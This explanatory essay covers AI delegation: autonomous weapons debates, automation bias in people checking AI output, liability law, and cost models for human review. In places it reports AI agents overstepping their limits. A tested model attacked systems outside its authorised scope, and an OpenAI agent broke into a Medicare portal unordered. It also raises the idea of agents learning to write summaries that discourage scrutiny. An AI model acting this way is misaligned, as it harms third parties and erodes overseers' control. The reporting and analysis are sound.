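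Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, objects on different grounds. He argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If an autonomous weapon makes its own decisions, neither its programmer nor the commander who sent it seems to deserve the blame for a massacre, and punishing a machine makes no sense. This objection applies even if the weapon makes fewer errors than people do. A defender of Arkin can reply that the victims would rather be alive than have someone to blame. That reply is strong if the weapon does spare civilians, but there is no evidence yet that it would.

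The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the decision to kill requires human judgement. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but they don't specify, for example, how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. Asaro thinks a person has to weigh the particular lives at stake, much as a court has to hear a case before it passes sentence. In his view, a machine that only produced the same answers as a person would not meet the requirements of law and morality.

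In the experiments with judges, models applied stated legal rules more consistently than the judges did. This supports Arkin where the rule is clear, such as a ban on attacking a marked hospital. The test of excessive harm is much less like a rule. An experienced officer might apply it better than a machine or might just be less consistent, and no experiment has compared the two in combat. Soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order, whereas Arkin's robot would refuse only while its owners left the governor switched on.

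US policy takes a middle position. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for realistic testing, and for senior officials to review certain weapons before they are developed or fielded, but it doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every target. The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation. A person who switches on a missile defence system and lets it choose among incoming missiles has exercised some judgement, though not about any particular shot.

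In February 2026 this question led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose models the US military was using. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but that today's AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

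The Pentagon's argument was mainly about authority. It said that the law and its own policies already governed such weapons, and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use what they buy. When Anthropic refused to change its position, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is closer to Arkin's position than to Sparrow's or Asaro's. It would be much weaker if tests showed that the systems had become reliable enough, though he also wanted proper oversight of their use. Such tests would have to measure whether a weapon stays within its orders as well as whether it hits what it aims at. In the AISI tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked systems outside the scope of its orders even after the testers had told it explicitly which ones were allowed. A weapon that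 attacked people outside its orders would be unacceptable even if it did so far less often.

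## Does a human checker catch the machine's errors?

A person who checks an AI agent's work will catch some errors, but often far fewer than their own skill would suggest. The machine's answer influences the checker, and both tend to find the same cases hard. In one study, doctors caught about a third of a model's errors and ended up with a wrong answer in about a tenth of the cases where the model was right.

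### Two pairs of eyes

Suppose an agent gets 1% of orders wrong, and a checker would miss 5% of errors. If the two failures are independent, an error gets through on 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of orders, or one in 2,000. This calculation overstates how much the checker helps if the checker is more likely to fail on orders the agent got wrong.

THERP, a method nuclear engineers use to estimate human error, has formulas for cases where the checker doesn't work independently. In the table, p is the checker's chance of failing when working independently, here 5%.

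| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses the error | If p is 5% | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 5% | 1 in 2,000 orders |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 10% | 1 in about 1,030 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 19% | 1 in about 540 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 53% | 1 in about 190 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Each formula can be rewritten as d + (1 − d) × p. In a fraction d of cases, the first error leads the checker to fail too, and in the rest the checker fails at the usual rate, p. The value of d is 1/20 at low dependence, 1/7 at moderate dependence and 1/2 at high dependence.

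Hiring a better checker therefore achieves little when dependence is high. Cutting p from 5% to 1% lowers the chance of a miss only from 52.5% to 50.5%, whereas keeping p at 5% and reducing dependence from high to moderate lowers it to 19%. Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement, and would normally assume more between two people working side by side than between a worker and an inspector who arrives the next day.

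### Seeing the machine's answer first

People who check a machine's work usually see its answer before forming their own, and may then accept it without enough scrutiny. This is called *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. A clerk makes an error of commission by paying the wrong account because the software suggested it, and an error of omission by missing a duplicate invoice because the software didn't flag it.

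In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of automation in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished automation bias from *complacency*, a general tendency to rely on the machine, and explained both by how people divide their limited attention. Someone with several jobs will give less attention to the one a machine usually gets right.

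People can do a worse job of checking a machine when it is more accurate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI system read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

The most dramatic figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%. The flawless start probably made the radiologists more likely to accept the later errors, so the drop may be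 smaller with other systems.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Pathologists and other experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate must have been higher among the cases where automation bias could have occurred, because the 560 also include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Correct advice led experts to fix 29 wrong judgements, so on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made their estimates further off when they did.

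### Doctors given planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors were given the model's real recommendations, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

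Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The doctors averaged 84.9% with the real recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases contained an error, so the gap in those three was probably about 28 points, assuming the errors didn't affect the other cases.

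No group worked without AI, so the doctors who received errors might have done as well as they would have alone. Part of the gap between the groups could come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice. The trial also doesn't show that the course was useless, because everyone had taken it.

The later trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy on 72 doctors using ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three LLMs from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). They saw the benchmark accuracy and the ratings together, so either could account for the gain. The traffic light would also probably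 miss errors that all the models share.

### Counting what the checkers caught

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered each question on their own, then saw an LLM's answer and its sources, and could change their answer. The LLM had searched textbooks, guidelines and case reports. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the LLM's answers.

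The published counts also show how well the doctors worked as checkers.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The doctors caught 31 of the model's 92 errors. The model was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the doctors would have scored higher by copying all of its answers.

The doctors' errors depended on the model's in two ways. Before seeing the model's answers, the doctors were wrong in 29% of all cases but in 48% (44 of 92) of the cases the model got wrong, presumably because some questions were hard for both. After seeing the model's wrong answers, they also gave up 17 of their 48 correct ones, and in the end they missed 66% of the model's errors. For a checker who is wrong 29% of the time, THERP's formula for high dependence predicts 65%. The close match is partly luck, but assuming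 independent failures would have given a far too low estimate of 29%.

The model's errors were more persuasive when its sources seemed to support them. Doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the cited sources seemed to support the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Giving the sources some weight was reasonable, since the model was right on 93% of the questions where most doctors saw support and 66% of the others. However, the doctors judged the support themselves, and those already persuaded by an answer may have been quicker to see support for it.

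### Rejecting good answers

In 61 of the 67 cases where the model was right and the doctor's final answer was wrong, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not switch to the correct one after seeing it.

People sometimes reject a machine's good output because they have seen it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues called this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. The dermatologists may have reacted this way, or they may have trusted their own judgement more. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites other research in which people gave too little weight to correct AI advice. False alarms can also make people distrust a machine, according to *Trusting the Tool*. A nurse whose software flags 20 harmless orders a day may dismiss its warning about a dangerous one.

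Algorithm aversion does harm if a manager replaces a program that reads invoices with a clerk who makes more errors. But one error can sometimes justify dropping the program. If it has misread a date by assuming the American order, it may be doing the same with every invoice from that supplier, whereas a clerk's slip is weak evidence of an error on the next invoice.

### A person, a machine or both?

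*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored roughly 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (both figures are Hedges' *g*).

People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One team's experiments show both patterns.

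| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at judging when to overrule the machine. Someone who can identify most birds will recognise many of the AI's mistakes, but someone barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews has little basis for disagreeing with it.

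Comparing combinations with the higher of two solo scores is slightly unfair to the combinations, because chance partly determines which solo score is higher. The evidence also varied by date, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the combined effect was not clearly positive or negative in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

Newer studies have mostly supported the original result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the researchers' earlier set. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

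*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that had a similar result. Doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used the AI for a first or a second opinion. But doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

As models improve, they will overtake people at more tasks, and adding a human checker will more often lower average accuracy. The checker may still be useful. A person who wrongly rejects ten harmless answers but stops one fatal dose has lowered the average score while doing a good job. These studies mostly compare average performance, so they provide little evidence of how well people catch rare disasters.

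### More work than people can read

In most of these experiments, people had enough time to read what they were checking, but employees may not. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. Engineers there submit code changes as *pull requests*, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

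By the end of the period, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
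| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32% / 11%).

The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or human reviewers had never caught much. Any damage may also take longer to appear, since an engineer may not undo a change that makes the code harder to maintain. He and colleagues take the flat rate as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but not as proof that less human review is harmless.

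The volume of code seems to affect human review more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as other work by the same developer in the same month, and reviewers took about 20% longer over them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In these projects, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it.

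Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people also get worse at checking agents as they do more of it. Agents ask for permission so often that users develop *approval fatigue* and stop reading the requests. People who no longer do the work themselves also lose the skill to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the underlying problem an *irony of automation*: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

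Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents could learn to write confident summaries that discourage close reading. The company's silent approvals fit the first part of this account, but nobody has shown that the full feedback loop occurs. Their position paper also relies partly on users' own reports for its evidence about AI agents. A critic could say that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to read, while an agent asks people to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan.

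### Which checks work?

Reading an order back catches many misunderstandings when the controller listens for a few exact numbers. People checking longer and vaguer work need more help.

One option is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but the dermatologists decided first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. Deciding first also removes much of the benefit of delegating, because the checker has to do the task too.

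Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. For example, a link to the exact clause in a contract lets a lawyer confirm a deadline in seconds. A fluent argument for a diagnosis takes much longer to check and can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* cites a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not fix the problem.

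Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This evidence is new, since the 2024 analysis had found only three such experiments, and the studies that divided the work may also differ from the others in other ways. An insurer could try this by having an agent extract figures from claims and a person decide the disputed claims.

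Mitchell and colleagues list other measures, including taking breaks, rotating checkers between tasks, practicing regularly without AI, and barring people from giving approvals they gain from. Most of these draw on research into fatigue and automation, and the paper does not test them on people who oversee AI agents.

Another suggestion is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the checker finds them. This lets the principal estimate the checker's catch rate, even if the checker doesn't notice their own fatigue. If a checker catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. If the same checker has found 30 real errors, there were probably about 50, and about 20 got through.

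The estimate depends on which errors are planted. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, experienced users of AI agents rated the most severe kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. If the planted errors are mostly typing mistakes, the checker will seem better at finding serious errors than they are.

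## Who answers when a machine carries out an order wrongly?

When an AI agent causes harm that no checker catches, someone has to bear the loss, and the victim may also want someone to blame. So far the law mostly places responsibility on the companies that make or use the machine. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves the blame when nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. Some victims may struggle to get compensation, particularly if they have lost only money.

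### When people carry out orders

If a delivery driver injures a cyclist on his round, English and American law let the cyclist sue the driver's employer, even if the employer chose and trained the driver carefully. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. It covers wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, so the employer usually isn't liable if the driver borrows the van on a Sunday to visit friends. The driver is liable too, but the employer is more likely to have money or insurance.

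At the Nuremberg trials after the Second World War, Nazi defendants argued that they had only followed orders. In 1950, the UN's International Law Commission summarised the tribunal's answer as Principle IV, under which an order from a government or superior doesn't relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". Someone who had no real chance to refuse might still have a defence.

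Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has a different exception. It excuses a person who obeyed an order only if they had a legal duty to obey it, they didn't know it was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the exception matters mainly for war crimes. It might excuse a gunner who shells a building because his commander described it as an ammunition store, but it would not excuse a soldier who shoots prisoners on command.

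These rules deter carelessness and crime by making people liable to pay or go to prison, and damages compensate the victim. A trial or inquiry also makes people explain what happened, which can help the organisation learn. An AI agent has no money to pay a victim and no reason to fear prison. A company can still pay for the harm and change the system, but it may be harder to say who deserves the blame.

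### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*, meaning that they can do harm for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee or control.
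3. The machine itself isn't the kind of thing that can bear responsibility.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument against autonomous weapons, described earlier, applies similar reasoning to the programmer, the commander and the weapon.

Critics mostly dispute the first step. A dog's owner can't predict each bite but knows that dogs bite, so we expect the owner to use a lead. Similarly, a company whose AI agent makes 10,000 payments can't tell which ones will go wrong, but if its tests show an error rate of 1%, it knows to expect about 100 errors. Measuring error rates therefore closes part of the gap, because the company can no longer say it didn't expect errors.

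This reply works less well for a kind of failure nobody has seen before. It also shows only that the company is responsible for taking a risk. If the company tested the agent thoroughly, warned its customers and got the error rate down to one in a million, it may not deserve blame for an error that kills someone.

Another reply is that a company or commander can accept responsibility in advance as a condition of using the machine. That could guarantee compensation, but a family whose child has died from a wrong dose may want more than a payment. Sparrow considered this reply for commanders and thought that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it.

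Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people use the term "responsibility gap" for at least four problems, which need different remedies. The table applies their scheme to a government office that uses an AI agent to decide benefit claims, with example remedies.

| Gap | What could happen | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A claimant is harmed after the agent wrongly stops her payments, but nobody was careless enough to deserve punishment | Clear duties to test and supervise the agent |
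| Moral accountability | The official who signed the letter can't explain the decision to her | A system whose reasons the official can follow |
| Public accountability | The office can't tell a court or parliament how it decides claims | Records and outside audits |
| Active responsibility | The designers and managers never thought that preventing this harm was their job | A named person in charge of each risk |

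Their general remedy is *meaningful human control*. The system should respond to the reasons that matter to people, and at least one person involved should understand what it can do and their own responsibility for it. The scheme is useful because fixing one gap can leave the others open. For example, an insurer might pay the claimant in full, but nobody there can explain why her payments stopped.

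### Blaming the nearest person

An organisation can also be too quick to find someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over it. In her account, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

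One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blamed the pilots. They did make serious errors, but Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice at suddenly taking control. Her evidence comes from a few well-known accidents, so it shows that blame can be misplaced but not how often this happens.

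The same could easily happen to people who check AI agents. The dermatologists described earlier missed 66% of a model's errors, although they had time to read each answer. A clerk who approves 300 payments a day may do no better. If the company dismisses the clerk after one bad payment, it punishes the person least able to prevent the next one and may leave the faulty agent running. Before blaming a checker, a manager should ask whether that person had the time, information and authority to stop the error. Planting errors for checkers to find can help answer this. If competent checkers find only 60% of them under normal conditions, a single miss is weak evidence of negligence.

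### A chatbot's promise

The best-known ruling on an AI system's bad advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site said they couldn't apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused a refund.

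Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", wording that a BBC report wrongly attributed to the airline. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

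The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, so the ruling doesn't make companies liable for every chatbot error. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. A company with good test records and a clear contract might do better. The case concerned what a chatbot told a customer, so it leaves open how a court would treat an AI agent that books the wrong flight.

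### California removes an excuse

California has since banned the defence that the tribunal described. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The ban was a precaution, since no defendant had yet won with that argument, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

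Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed an earlier draft of the law. They feared it would stop defendants from presenting evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was partly at fault. The final version expressly allows such evidence.

The responsibility gap could therefore reappear in court. A company can't argue that its AI agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Foreseeability is also the first step in Matthias's argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame to systems that learn. No court appears to have ruled yet on how to distinguish the banned argument from the permitted one.

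### Liability without fault in the EU

The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A company that sells another firm's AI agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer, and it can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

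The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove one, as long as the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

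However, the directive covers only people, not companies, and only certain kinds of damage.

| What a defective AI agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Gives a patient the wrong dose, which injures her | Yes |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data are professional |
| Quotes a traveller the wrong fare | No, because the traveller loses only money |

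Moffatt would therefore have had no claim under the directive, but customers in a similar position can still bring claims under national contract and negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

Under the directive's version of the foreseeability defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company whose AI agent invents a missing dose would find this hard to prove, because researchers have documented such inventions many times. The defence could succeed for a new kind of failure.

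Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some were late. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an Irish law firm's guide, reported on 4 December that Ireland had still not published a draft. Germany had made much more progress than Spain, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The older rules will continue to cover products already on the market. Britain may follow the EU. Its Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products, but its final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

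### Delayed duties and a withdrawn law

To prevent harm, the EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the oversight duties for years. The delay may still prevent some bad oversight if companies use the time to give the people checking these systems real power to intervene, instead of just naming someone to blame.

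The European Commission also proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate about it in the European Parliament in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted a liability law, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. Her argument is weaker because the Act's duties for high-risk systems are not in force. Even if they were, rules on how a company must run its system don't by themselves compensate someone it harms.

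According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, Italy has its own decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets courts presume an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise. The decree also makes it a crime to leave required safeguards or human oversight out of a high-risk system if doing so endangers life or public safety.

### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though nobody had ordered it to. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents presented to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency, then turned to a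 portal that publishes Medicare statistics.

The agent found a way to run instructions on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. The government believed that the agent had not accessed personal information, but was still investigating.

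| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
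| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the break-in and another four to report it, which it did by emailing a mailbox that the public uses to report security weaknesses. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long". The government was slow too. Its staff took about 36 hours to see the email, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

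Albanese warned of legal consequences. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. In the United States, several senators have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports.

The case is awkward for liability law because the known damage was small. If the agent took no personal data and broke nothing, the government could claim little beyond the cost of its investigation. Hacking laws generally punish people who mean to get in without permission, and OpenAI had asked only for research. Australia most needed a prompt and full explanation, so a law requiring companies to report such incidents within days would have helped more than a right to damages.

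### Who pays and who keeps the records

Whoever bears a loss has the strongest reason to prevent it. Suppose a company's AI agent makes 10,000 payments a year and gets 1% of them wrong, at an average loss of £200. The errors cost £20,000 a year. A checking system that costs £8,000 a year would stop 60% of them and save £12,000. If the company bears all the losses, it gains £4,000 by installing the system. If its contracts pass three-quarters of the losses to customers, the system saves the company only £3,000, which is less than the £8,000 cost, so the company has no financial reason to install it.

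ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan uses such contracts, leaving the losses from its AI agent with the client. This gives clients a reason to supervise the agent, but they probably can't retrain it or fix its software. The new directive wouldn't help them, because it doesn't cover lost money. If the supplier had to pay for everything, however, clients would have less reason to give clear orders. Vague orders also make it easier to be dishonest, as the die game showed, and being able to blame the machine would give a principal even less reason to be precise. The loss should therefore fall mainly on whoever can prevent the error most cheaply. Within an organisation, that may not be the employee who gave the order.

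Anyone dividing up a loss first has to find out what went wrong, which can be easier when an AI agent made the mistake. A nurse may not remember why she picked up the wrong vial, but software can record every command an agent gives and every file it opens. Investigators can also give a copy of the agent the same order many times to see how often the error recurs. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by reviewing billions of past runs, and no hospital could review its nurses' work this way. The agent's written reasoning is a less dependable record than the log of its actions.

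Logs can also protect a careful company. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* advises companies to keep test results, monitoring logs and evidence of human oversight, which can show that they took reasonable care. The EU directive lets courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. But a company has to disclose only the evidence it has, so one that kept no logs may have nothing to hand over. The victim would then have to rely on the directive's other presumption, for complex technology.

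The supplier often holds the logs and may be reluctant to share them after an accident. A principal should secure access in the contract before giving the agent its first order.

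## How should the costs and benefits of delegating be worked out?

A principal who knows how often each agent errs, how well the checker works and who bears the losses from mistakes can compare the cost of each way of doing a task. In the example below, an AI agent with a human checker costs less than either a person or an unchecked agent, as long as the checker catches enough errors. The comparison is less dependable when errors are catastrophic, happen together, or harm someone other than the principal.

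### Three ways to do one task

Suppose an office has to process a claim. A person can do it, an AI agent can do it unchecked, or the agent can do it and a person can check the result. Comparing these options requires seven numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Cost of having a person do the task | $20 |
| h | Person's error rate | 2% |
| A | Cost of having the AI do the task | $1 |
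| a | AI's error rate | 5% |
| V | Cost of one check | $6 |
| c | Share of the AI's errors that the checker catches | 80% |
| L | Average loss from an error that gets through | $500 |

When the checker catches an error, a person redoes the task at the usual cost and with the usual error rate. The *expected cost*, meaning the average over many such tasks, is then

- person: H + hL
- AI, unchecked: A + aL
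- AI, checked: A + V + acH + [a(1 − c) + ach]L

In the checked case, the agent and the check cost $7 per task. The checker catches an error in 4% of tasks (0.05 × 0.8), and redoing those adds an average of 80 cents per task. The checker misses the agent's error in another 1% of tasks, and the person redoing the caught tasks makes a new error in 0.08% of all tasks (0.04 × 0.02). So 1.08% of tasks end in an error, which adds an average of $5.40 per task and brings the total to $13.20.

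| Loss per error | Person | AI, unchecked | AI, checker catches 80% | AI, checker catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $30 | $26 | $13.20 | $24.95 |
| $5,000 | $120 | $251 | $61.80 | $183.80 |

When the loss is $5,000, the checked agent costs about half as much as the person if the checker is good, but about 50% more if the checker is poor, which makes the person the best choice.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a more general model, in which a worker delegates with probability d. In the symbols above, the chance of success is

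(1 − d)(1 − h) + d[(1 − a) + ac(1 − h)]

The part before the plus sign covers tasks the worker does alone. The rest covers delegated tasks that the AI gets right, or that it gets wrong and the worker catches and corrects. The share of errors the worker catches rises with the effort they put into checking, but each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before.

### The loss at which the choice changes

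Few principals know exactly what an error costs them, so it helps to work out the loss at which two options cost the same. For the person and the unchecked agent, H + hL = A + aL, which gives

L = (H − A) / (a − h) = 19 / 0.03 ≈ $633

If an error costs less than $633, the agent's low price makes up for its extra errors. The same method can be used to decide whether to add a check. A check that catches 80% of errors costs $6.80 per task, including the redone work, and prevents an error in 3.92% of tasks. It is worth adding if an error costs more than 6.80 / 0.0392, or about $173.

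| Checker catches | Unchecked AI is cheapest | Checked AI is cheapest | Person is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of errors | Below $173 | Above $173 | Never |
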